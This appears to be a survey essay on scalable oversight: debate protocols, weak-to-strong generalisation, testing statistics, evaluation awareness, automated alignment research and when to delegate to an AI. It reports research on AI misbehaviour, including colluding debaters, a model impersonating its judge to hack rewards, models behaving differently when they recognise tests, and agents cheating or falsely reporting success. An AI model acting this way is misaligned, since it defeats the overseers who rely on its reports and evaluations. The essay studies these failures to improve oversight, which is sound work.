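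Both results assume that debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds a wrong step if there is one. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, drops this assumption. In its version, an honest debater with realistic computing power can beat a dishonest one with unlimited power, and the judge consults human judgement only a few times relative to the argument's length. But the debaters have to write out the entire argument in steps that a human could judge. The coder would have to document how and why every part of the program works, thoroughly enough to answer every plausible criticism in advance. Although no human has to read all of this, a human must be able to understand any part of it.

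"A few times" can still mean millions of human answers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes the version of the protocol for questions on which human judgement varies from one asking to the next. Alice states how likely a "yes" is at each step, Bob may stop her to dispute a figure, and the judge then collects many human answers to that one question. The number of answers does not grow with the length of the argument. But if the conclusion's sensitivity to errors is set to a modest value of 1, the protocol's formula requires about 20 million answers. The theorem describes how the required work grows and shouldn't be used to estimate how much a real debate would need.

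Holland and colleagues also point out that even when the verdict is correct, Alice can choose among honest ways of winning. If she has to show that a bridge is unsafe, she can pick evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, which she wasn't asked to prove. They prove that she can slant every step very slightly with almost no effect on her chance of winning, and that the hints add up over many steps. Bob can catch this by challenging her average slant over a long run of steps, but this makes more work for the judge. The result is theoretical and does not measure how much people would be swayed, but it gives a judge less reason to trust the general impression a debate leaves than to trust its verdict.

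### When neither side can find the flaw

Debate has a more basic weakness, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. To support her claim, she divides the numbers from 2 to its square root into a thousand ranges and states, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob runs a standard test, which shows that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. If the number is the product of two different primes, exactly one of Alice's thousand statements is false, but finding it may take vastly more computing than the test did. Bob knows that the argument is wrong, but if he has to guess which statement is false, he will be wrong 999 times out of 1,000. Alice may not know which one it is either.

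Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that this problem arose naturally in earlier experiments with debate. It is serious because, when an able and willing opponent finds no fault in the code, the judge can no longer infer that none exists.

Their answer, first published in 2025, is prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each smaller claim is. Alice then chooses one and argues that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues about that claim. In the example, Bob can give every range a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a factor, which is enough to undermine the claim that none of them does. To beat him, Alice would have to name a range where the chance is clearly different, and she cannot do that without finding the factor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can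 always produce probabilities that Alice cannot fault on average, using not much more computing power than she does.

Alice can lose the debate with the same argument even when the number really is prime. A dishonest Bob can again assign each range a 1 in 1,000 chance. Alice knows that the true chance is zero, but the difference is too small for her to win by pointing it out. She therefore needs what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument, in which small changes to the probabilities of the smaller claims make little difference to the conclusion.

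To argue that a number is prime, Alice could use a common test that involves a randomly chosen number each time. A prime always passes, while a number that isn't prime passes at most a quarter of the time. If Alice argues that her number passed nearly all of a hundred such tests, a little doubt about each test does no harm. Similarly, a coder can supply enough tests of a program to convince Bob even if he doubts each one a little.

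The method needs stable arguments to be useful, because the debate rejects a true claim if Alice has no stable argument for it. It is safe without them, because an honest Bob can still win on average when Alice's claim is false. The original paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers found and repaired the error and are co-authors of the corrected version of July 2026.

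*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), led by two of the same researchers, describes a simpler protocol. Bob either disputes a smaller claim or objects that Alice's whole argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses if he can show that it is. Suppose an AI research agent has made a statistical assumption, and everyone agrees to accept it if most of the correct published papers on the subject support it. Alice says that 66 of 99 papers do. If she is wrong about the assumption, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false, and Bob has better than a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false one by checking one at random. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single false claim could overturn the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The new protocol lets him object that her argument is too sensitive instead.

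The saving grows with depth. If the claim about each paper needs an argument of the same kind, repeated for three levels, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. Bob's random path still ends at a false one at least 1 time in 64, so about 300 repetitions would expose a false claim 99% of the time. This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using only people's answers to questions. Doing substantially better would therefore require knowing something about how people judge.

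### Learning from a weaker teacher

In weak-to-strong generalisation, which Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2023, a weaker supervisor labels examples as well as it can, without splitting up the questions, and a stronger model trains on the labels. Researchers then test whether the stronger model does the task better than its supervisor. This can happen because the stronger model may have already learned a lot about the task, so the labels only have to indicate what people want from it.

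Suppose people label computer programs as safe or unsafe and get 10% wrong. If their mistakes are random, the simplest rule that fits the labels may well be whether a program is actually safe, and the model can learn that rule despite the mistakes. If people always label unsafe programs with tidy comments as safe, the model can fit the labels better by learning what people *think* is safe. They would not notice, because they would make the same mistakes when checking its answers. People need to understand the easy cases well enough to label them, and for the hard ones they trust that the model has learned the rule they meant.

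### What each proposal takes for granted

| Proposal | Splitting the question | Human judgement | A side that can find flaws | No collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | A person must be able to split the question and combine the answers | Reliable about how the parts fit together | No opponent; errors in the copies' answers can go unnoticed | The copies must not coordinate on false answers |
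| Recursive reward modelling | The helpers' reports must cover what matters | Reliable about results, given the reports | The helpers must report faults | The helpers must not favour the system they help to rate |
| Debate (original) | The debaters must reduce the dispute to a small claim | Reliable about that claim | An honest debater with unlimited computing power | The debaters must truly oppose each other |
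| Doubly efficient debate | The whole argument must consist of steps a human could judge | Reliable about any one step | An honest debater with realistic computing power | As above |
| Prover-estimator debate | True claims need a stable argument | Reliable about small claims | An honest estimator who knows how much to doubt, without having to locate the flaw | As above |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Not needed | Labels mostly right, without errors the model can learn | Not used | Not applicable with a single model |

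The theorems about debate guarantee that one honest debater can defeat any opponent, but they offer no protection if neither debater is honest. In practice, both debaters are often copies of one model. Each copy is rewarded only when the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other, as long as the reward is what motivates it. Two copies of a scheming model might share a goal that matters more to them than winning. They could then argue about minor points in front of the judge without exposing each other's deception.

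### Experiments with debates and weaker judges

In several early experiments, debaters argued about a text that the judge could not see. Researchers usually compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, often a wrong one that the researchers assigned. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped judges in this setting, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weaker AI models judge stronger ones on mathematics, code and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank, and judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered alone. Some of the earlier benefit probably came from debaters quoting the hidden text, and that part of the benefit tells us little about whether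 debate helps a judge evaluate an argument.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how oversight fares as the gap in ability widens. They had AI models play four games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent from getting away with something, and fitted curves that relate skill in each game to general ability. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system that chess uses. A player 400 points ahead wins about 91% of the time in an ordinary match. From the curves they calculated how often oversight would succeed if a trusted model supervised a slightly stronger one, which then supervised the next, until the last model was 400 points above the first:

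| Game | What the guard has to do | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate did best, partly because stronger judges performed better while stronger debaters became no better at fooling them. Even with debate, the chain of oversight would fail almost half the time, and more often as the capability gap widens. The games are only rough models of real oversight, and Engels and colleagues assumed that debaters would genuinely oppose each other, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

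AI models played the judge in all these games. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested people instead, telling them that the AI was usually but not always right. In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They were right about 55% of the time on their own and 71% after questioning a chatbot. The chatbot alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both options. This did not significantly raise their overall accuracy, although they did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong.

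In the second study, 106 paid freelancers answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All of them saw an AI answer first, and again 75% of those answers were right. Half also received a list of things to look up, which the same AI had written to help them test its answer. Those with the list got 73% right, and the others got 74%. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answers as they researched, even when the answers were wrong. Most people would oversee an AI this way, but hours of research made the freelancers no more accurate than if they had accepted every AI answer. The AI models in both studies are old, but with a more accurate model, it would be even harder to do better than accepting its answers.

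*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result for people. The researchers ran five experiments with 507 human judges on little-known scientific and technical developments, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. After two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three rounds, with at most 100 words a turn, the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser produced no gain (51.3% before, 48.8% after). When the researchers combined several people's verdicts in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

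One likely reason for the difference is that Carro's judges did not know which answer the AI believed, so they could not defer to it and had to weigh the arguments. Recchia's participants in the second study saw the AI's answer before they began their research. Real overseers usually know the AI's answer too, since they are supposed to check it. And a score of 57.6% is still poor on a question with two options, where guessing gets 50%.

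Debate had mixed effects on the AI judges in Carro's experiments. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be chance. Elasky and colleagues have the best explanation so far of why debate helps some AI judges and not others. They gave five pairs of models 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles. The stronger model in each pair proposed an answer and, in a separate role, criticised it, and the weaker one judged whether the answer was correct. In three of the pairs, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than when it heard only the proposer. In the other two, debate made no real difference. The score averages how well a judge handles right and wrong answers, and most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers.

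Unlike the others, the successful pairs had critics that were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and judges that checked what the critic said, for example by running its counterexample through the program. In the pairs that gained nothing, judges relied on the critic and summarised its argument. Researchers reviewed correct verdicts from one of these judges and found that it had done its own checking in 67–82% of them when it heard only the proposer, but in 16–31% when there was also a critic. Further rounds of rebuttal did not help either group. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

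These experiments measured verdicts on models that had finished training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate during training, as its inventors intended. A model at Google DeepMind learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to fool it. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its scores kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic in the debate, these tricks largely disappeared and accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

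This is the strongest evidence yet that debate can be useful in practice, but the researchers had to manage the contest closely. In early runs the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, until they limited it to 150 words. When they deliberately weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and errors, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply corrected much of this. Kenton and colleagues think the players will end up fooling the judge unless someone restricts them. The researchers could tell when the judge was fooled because mathematics problems have known answers, but a transit plan has no known answer to check against.

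### How much understanding the proposals save

Weak-to-strong generalisation is the only proposal meant to work without any human understanding of the hard cases. People label the cases they understand and trust the model to extend the rule to the ones they don't. If the model extends it wrongly, the method gives them no way to find out.

The other proposals reduce how much a person has to understand. Debate reduces it the most, from a whole program to the version number of a library. But the judge must be able to check that last claim and must actually check it, which the judges who only summarised their critics failed to do. Someone also has to understand how the small claims support the large one. In the example from Li and colleagues, everyone agreed beforehand to accept the assumption if most correct papers supported it. If the literature as a whole is biased, two perfect debaters will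 lead the judge to the wrong answer without breaking a rule. Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling leave more of this work to the person, who has to decide which questions matter and what the answers together imply.

People take on trust what they no longer need to understand, and what they trust depends on the proposal. In amplification and recursive reward modelling, they trust earlier versions of the AI or helpers that people trained with the same method, so a fault missed early can spread. In debate, they trust the rivalry between two systems. Debate seems the better choice as long as the two really are rivals and the critic is good enough, because it does not require either system to be honest by nature.

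In all of these methods, judges also see only a sample of what a model does. After training, the model meets questions that no judge has seen, and people have to trust that it will behave as it did when it was being scored. Amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate therefore all depend on the kind of generalisation that Burns and colleagues set out to study. This generalisation would fail if a scheming model could recognise when a judge was present.

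## Can tests and a good track record take the place of understanding?

Medicine, like scalable oversight, relies on samples. Researchers give a drug to a sample of patients, and if the patients do well, doctors prescribe it to millions of others, often without knowing how it works.

### The case from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors are right to rely on treatments that have been shown to work, even when no one knows why they work, and that hospitals should judge opaque AI systems the same way. People who expect experts to explain their advice have in mind fields like structural engineering. An engineer can say why a bridge needs a certain beam because engineers understand most of what affects a bridge. Doctors understand far less of what affects the body, and they prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked.

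Doctors have also relied on explanations that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible made cancer less likely to return. It took a series of clinical trials to show that this was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped early because those taking the supplements were developing lung cancer and dying at a higher rate than the control group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval for any use, although there was usually a theory of why they should work.

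London concludes that a careful trial is often better evidence than the theory behind it, and that a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate AI models is a "lethal prejudice". He would restrict each system to the specific decisions it has been tested on, try it on data from varied places, compare it with existing care in trials, and keep auditing it afterwards. He would require this even of systems with high scores. His position is close to computational reliabilism, with patients' health as the measure of success.

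The argument seems right for a tool that reads head scans. If the tool misses fewer bleeds than radiologists do, a hospital that rejects it for being opaque will miss bleeds it could have caught. Whether the argument extends to other AI systems depends on how much we can learn about them from a successful trial.

### How much a clean record shows

If a system's true failure rate is p, the probability that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so testers who see no failures in n trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

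Medical researchers use the rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a trial with no cases of a side effect does not show that the drug never causes it, and recommends reporting 3/n as the upper limit on the side effect's rate, where n is the number of patients. For *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, researchers planned to follow 1,250 patients who took the painkiller methoxyflurane. If none had developed liver problems, the true rate could still have been as high as 1 in 417.

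| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate consistent with them (95% confidence) | Failures this would allow in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

Ten thousand trials without a failure are enough to trust a tool that drafts emails, and probably one that reads scans, since radiologists make mistakes too. They are far too few for a system that will run a billion times and could cause a disaster with a single failure.

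Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined this problem for software whose failure could kill people. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. That is not excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. But if testers know nothing else about a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

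t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A system that has run without a failure has only an even chance of running that long again without one. Before testers could give it an even chance of lasting another billion hours, they would have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine or 114 years on a thousand.

Fixing faults as they appear does not solve this problem. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the rest take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

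A developer's good record with earlier products also provides only limited assurance about the next one. If a development method has succeeded in all n of the projects that used it, and people had no opinion of the method beforehand, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next product will fail to meet the standard. This calculation assumes that the new product is much like the old ones, but AI developers release new models because they can do things the old ones could not. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that adding a good record to a long test without failures raises confidence, but not dramatically.

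Some software is extremely reliable. American telephone switches reportedly had no more than three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large failure in January 1990. But people learned how reliable the switches were by running a great many of them for years. AI companies can learn about their chatbots in the same way, because users hold so many conversations with them that even fairly rare faults soon appear. This works for faults that a company can tolerate discovering after release.

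### Whether future cases resemble the tests

All these calculations assume that the tests are a fair sample of future use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Drugs are easier to test in this respect because human bodies are fairly similar. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* presents London's argument alongside the objection that trial results transfer less well for AI models than for drugs. A model can do much worse in a second hospital in the same city if the patients or records there differ.

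Using an AI tool can also change the cases it is later used on. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was accurate, because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where most of them recovered. But if a hospital had used the predictions to decide who could go home, asthmatic patients would have lost the treatment that was keeping them alive.

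London replies that the network did well at the task it had learned, predicting deaths under standard care, and that nobody had validated it for deciding who needed care. He is right, and his rule about specific decisions would have protected the patients. But recognizing that these were different tasks required knowing how hospitals treat asthma, because the accuracy score did not reveal the difference.

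A general-purpose chatbot has no single task to validate it on. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tried to make its tests more representative. The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, with users' permission, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then wrote the next reply, and the researchers counted how often it misbehaved to forecast its behavior after release. They later compared these forecasts with what the model did in real use.

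Across three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the true rates. When a type of misbehaviour had become much more or less common, the forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests built from prompts that earlier models had handled badly. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating that the researchers call calculator hacking. They expected it in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations and found it in 35.2, about 21 times as many. They think the forecast was too low mainly because their simulation did not match the conditions of real use closely enough.

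For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one. It was better mainly for the types of misbehaviour that had changed. A track record is therefore quite informative when successive models behave alike, but least informative about what is new in the next one. The simulation also has a limit like the one in the table above. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of conversations, or 30,000 in a billion.

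### Whether the system notices the test

An AI system might notice that it is being tested, which a pill in a drug trial cannot do. The patients in a drug trial can tell that they are in one, and because this may affect how they feel, researchers give some of them a dummy pill without telling patients which kind they have.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 AI models to sort records of AI interactions into tests and ordinary use. All of them did well above chance, and the newest model from each of the three major companies in the study did better than that company's older ones. This shows that the models can recognise tests when asked, but it does not show that they think about this unprompted or behave differently as a result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, acknowledges that when a model doesn't mention being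 tested, this is no evidence that it is unaware of the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, points out that safety benchmarks depend on an unstated assumption that behaviour under test is a reliable guide to behaviour in use.

The rule of three does not hold without this assumption. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real uses but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 999 out of every 1,000 tests. It has about a 90% chance of getting through 10,000 tests without a failure. The testers would conclude that it misbehaves at most 0.03% of the time, when the true rate is 33 times as high. More tests of the same kind would help very slowly, and would not help at all if the model recognised every one.

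Testers can respond as medical researchers do, by making the test harder to notice. The simulated conversations at OpenAI began with messages from real users, and the new models treated them as tests about as rarely as they did real conversations. Disguising a test is much harder in the situations that matter most. To find out whether an AI system would misuse control of a power grid, testers would have to give it control of a real grid or a convincing imitation.

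### Judging the work and judging the worker

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a textbook on string theory is accurate can check the equations or find out who wrote it. Most people do some of both, and the less physics they know, the more they rely on the writer's reputation. The contest that AlphaFold2 entered evaluated outputs, while a medical licensing board mostly evaluates the process, by asking how a surgeon trained.

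Carlsmith is interested in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. He thinks that process evaluation of an AI is a question about generalisation, namely whether the AI's work will be as good in areas where people can't check it as in areas where they can. Evidence can come from experiments on the AI's behaviour and from tools that reveal some of its internal workings. People usually have good reason to think that a human colleague is trying to do the job well, but Carlsmith notes that this kind of evidence is harder to get for an AI.

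In a later essay in the same series, Carlsmith says the central difficulty is "generalization without room for mistakes". At some point people may give an AI system an opportunity to do catastrophic harm, such as taking control from them, and rely on it to refuse. They can test it beforehand only in situations where a wrong choice would be harmless. If it makes the wrong choice in the real situation, they may not get another try.

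People can sometimes predict behaviour correctly in a situation they have never tested. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had it. Engineers landed people on the moon at the first attempt. But Carlsmith thinks AI is harder for several reasons. People may misjudge what the AI is doing even in the safe tests, or may fail to train the behaviour they want. They can't create some future situations in advance, such as one in which the AI has become much more intelligent. The AI may be trying to mislead them, and they cannot read its reasoning from its weights. A more capable AI could also do harm in more situations, which leaves people with fewer safe tests when they need them more.

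The analogy with drugs is weakest here. If a drug harms one patient in a thousand, the cases appear one at a time, and doctors who notice them can stop prescribing it. London's argument for acting on trials without an explanation depends on being able to correct the mistakes that trials miss.

Carlsmith still expects a great deal from studying behaviour. People already trust one another almost entirely on the basis of behaviour, and researchers can do experiments on an AI that would be impossible on a person. They can put the same system through thousands of situations, change one detail at a time, and see how each change to its training affects the results. Carlsmith thinks AI systems may soon undergo far more testing than the people society trusts most. Someone would still have to decide what the results implied about untested situations.

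### Errors that reviewers cannot see

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute think this last judgement could go badly wrong. In May 2026 they published *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate. They examine a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on whether the next model is safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next model is to be scheming. If the estimate is low enough, that model joins the agents doing the research and helps to assess its own successor.

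Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be convincing and catastrophically wrong even if the agents are not scheming and nobody is sabotaging the research.

Their argument starts from a distinction between crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, and fuzzy ones, which have no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, which anyone can do. In others, human judgement is systematically wrong, and adding reviewers doesn't help because they tend to make the same mistake. For example, physicists in the 19th century widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether.

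Experiments eventually corrected the physicists, and most sciences recover from bad judgement in this way. But researchers cannot safely release a powerful AI to see whether it does something terrible. They have to measure something else, such as its honesty in a test, and then judge what the result implies about the danger. That judgement is fuzzy, and if they get it wrong, they may find out only after releasing the model.

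Human researchers face the same problem, but Bowkis and colleagues think that AI agents would make it worse, chiefly because training rewards agents for work that people approve of. Suppose an untrained agent makes 100 errors in a body of research, 80 of a kind that reviewers notice and 20 that they don't. Training against the reviewers' objections could remove all 80. The research would then have only a fifth as many errors, but the reviewers could not detect any of those left. They would see a perfect record and might well rely on the agent for more important work.

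The agents' errors may also differ from human ones, so reviewers may not think to look for them. Reviewers will have more work to read and less time for each piece, and they may not understand some of the arguments. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. The testers could measure this easily because they knew that no honest solution existed, but reviewers of a new research result have no such knowledge.

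### Ten studies with one flaw

An assessment can also be wrong even when every study in it is careful and reports its uncertainty accurately. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is not scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of why AI models behave as they do, and the assessment's reader does not realise how much the evidence depends on that theory.

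Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose each study has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the model is dangerous only if all ten are wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is

0.1¹⁰ = 1 in 10 billion

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the shared theory is false, and that all ten studies are wrong if it is. Each study can still have a 10% chance of being wrong, half from the theory and half from its own mistakes. But the probability that all ten are wrong is now at least 5%. Someone who treated the studies as independent would underestimate this probability by a factor of 500 million.

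Ninety more studies based on the same theory would leave the risk at 5%. One study that did not use the theory, also with a 10% chance of being wrong, would cut it to 0.5%. Studies that share a theory are like the disciples of Goldman's guru, except that the studies may look quite different from one another and people may not know which theory they share.

Software engineers have met the same problem when separate teams write versions of the same critical program, as with Lean's kernels. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which this improved reliability much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. The teams made similar mistakes, and an input that was hard for one version was usually hard for the others. AI agents that share weights and training data are likely to have even more in common than two teams of programmers.

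Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods of scalable oversight can solve this. In a debate, small claims support the large one by logical steps. A safety assessment combines many probabilities, and nobody has fully worked out how they depend on one another, so a judge could be right about every small claim and still be wrong about the overall assessment. They suggest developing new methods and having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check properly.

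### What Anthropic's automated researchers show

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith partly answers these worries. He argues that a lot of alignment research is ordinary experimental science, which humans have a good record of evaluating. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to solve the same evaluation problems in fields like biology. He would therefore automate the experimental work first and use it to improve the methods for checking everything else. He agrees that people are much worse at evaluating research on questions that no experiment can settle, and that every safety case needs some of this research, if only to combine the evidence. Unlike Bowkis and colleagues, he is cautiously optimistic that humans can do most of it themselves until they have AI researchers they can trust.

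The best evidence so far that the experimental part can work came from Anthropic in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and inventing facts. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods and testing them. A separate program scored every trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents never saw the test questions. A method scored zero unless it improved the model's results on every benchmark.

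For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model's score on another benchmark that the agents did not know about. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held up when another AI questioned the models in scenarios it made up. The agents also did better than 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea. Chen and colleagues caution that this was not a direct comparison, since the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

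The blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports a trial closer to the plan that worries Bowkis and colleagues, in which a weaker model helps align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training.

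These impressive results count against any claim that AI cannot do useful safety research under human control. But they do not test Bowkis and colleagues' argument, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. People chose the ten faults and the benchmarks before the agents began, so the agents never had to decide what to measure. And no one had to judge from the scores whether a powerful model would be safe to release.

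Some details of the study illustrate the worries. When the agents worked with only one benchmark, their improvements did not generalise, so the researchers' choice of several good ones mattered a lot. Every method also had to pass a check for damage to the model's general abilities. All ten winning methods passed, yet all ten models became worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The check used only 200 test prompts, so it could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

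A monitoring system caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score. None of the cheating produced a winning method, but the count includes only what the monitor caught. Outsiders often lack the records they would need to look for such cheating. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found published code for 83% of them, but published random seeds or logs, which are needed to reproduce a run, for only 38%.

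In the main experiments, Claude models also did the research, approved the code, looked for cheating and carried out the final audits. The rule-based benchmarks offered some protection because they did not depend on any model's judgment. But a blind spot common to Claude models could have affected all the other checks, just as a false theory would affect all ten studies.

Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that would test their argument more directly. One team could hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with help from AI agents, tried to find them. Or researchers could give agents the notes from a finished project whose results came out after the agents' training, and see whether the agents reach the right conclusions. Either experiment would give the reviewers their own track record on the kinds of judgements that a safety assessment requires.

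## When is it rational to let an AI decide?

However good the evidence about an AI system is, an overseer still has to choose whether to treat the system as an adviser and make the final decision, or let it act without asking. Philosophers who write about experts and authority have mostly asked what a layperson should believe. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, connect belief to action by arguing that a person who defers to an expert would be willing to give that expert power of attorney, so that decisions are based on the expert's opinions instead of the person's own.

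### Handing over every decision

In their theory, a decision problem is a set of options, each with a payoff in every state the world might be in. The person who may delegate is the principal, and whoever would decide instead is the agent. The principal works out each option's expected payoff, the average of its payoffs weighted by how probable she thinks the states are, and picks the option with the highest. The agent does the same with its own probabilities, which she does not know in advance. She *values* the agent, in the technical sense, if in every decision problem she expects to do at least as well by delegating as by choosing for herself.

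Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, apply this theory to AI. Their simplest example has two states and could describe an engineer who knows that a fault is in either the database or the network. She thinks the two equally likely. Repairing the right part is worth 1, and repairing the wrong part is worth −1. She doesn't know what the AI thinks, but she knows how its opinion depends on where the fault is:

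| Where the fault is | AI's confidence in "database" | AI's confidence in "network" | What the AI repairs | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 80% | 20% | Database | 1 |
| Network | 10% | 90% | Network | 1 |

If the engineer chooses for herself, she has an even chance of being right, and her expected payoff is 0. If she delegates to the AI, it is 1, because the AI, though never certain, always gives the true state the higher probability. Dorst and colleagues also describe an anti-expert, which gives the true state a probability of only 20%. It would always repair the wrong part, so delegating to it has an expected payoff of −1.

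The engineer needs what Dorst and colleagues call total trust before she can hand over every possible decision. Let X be any quantity that depends on the state of the world, such as the hours a repair will save. The principal totally trusts the agent if, for every such X and every number t,

E[X | the agent expects X to be at least t] ≥ t

For example, if she learned only that the AI expects a repair to save at least 10 hours, she would expect it to save at least 10 hours too.

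Dorst and colleagues prove that a principal values an agent exactly when she totally trusts it. To see why valuing requires total trust, suppose the AI sometimes expects a project to earn at least £100,000, but the principal, on learning this, would expect only £80,000. If the alternative were a sure payment of just under £100,000, the AI would choose the project when she would prefer the payment, so she should make this decision herself. For the other half of the proof, suppose she totally trusts the AI and there are only two options. The AI picks the first if it expects that option to pay at least as much as the second. Learning this would make her expect the same, so she has no reason to overrule it.

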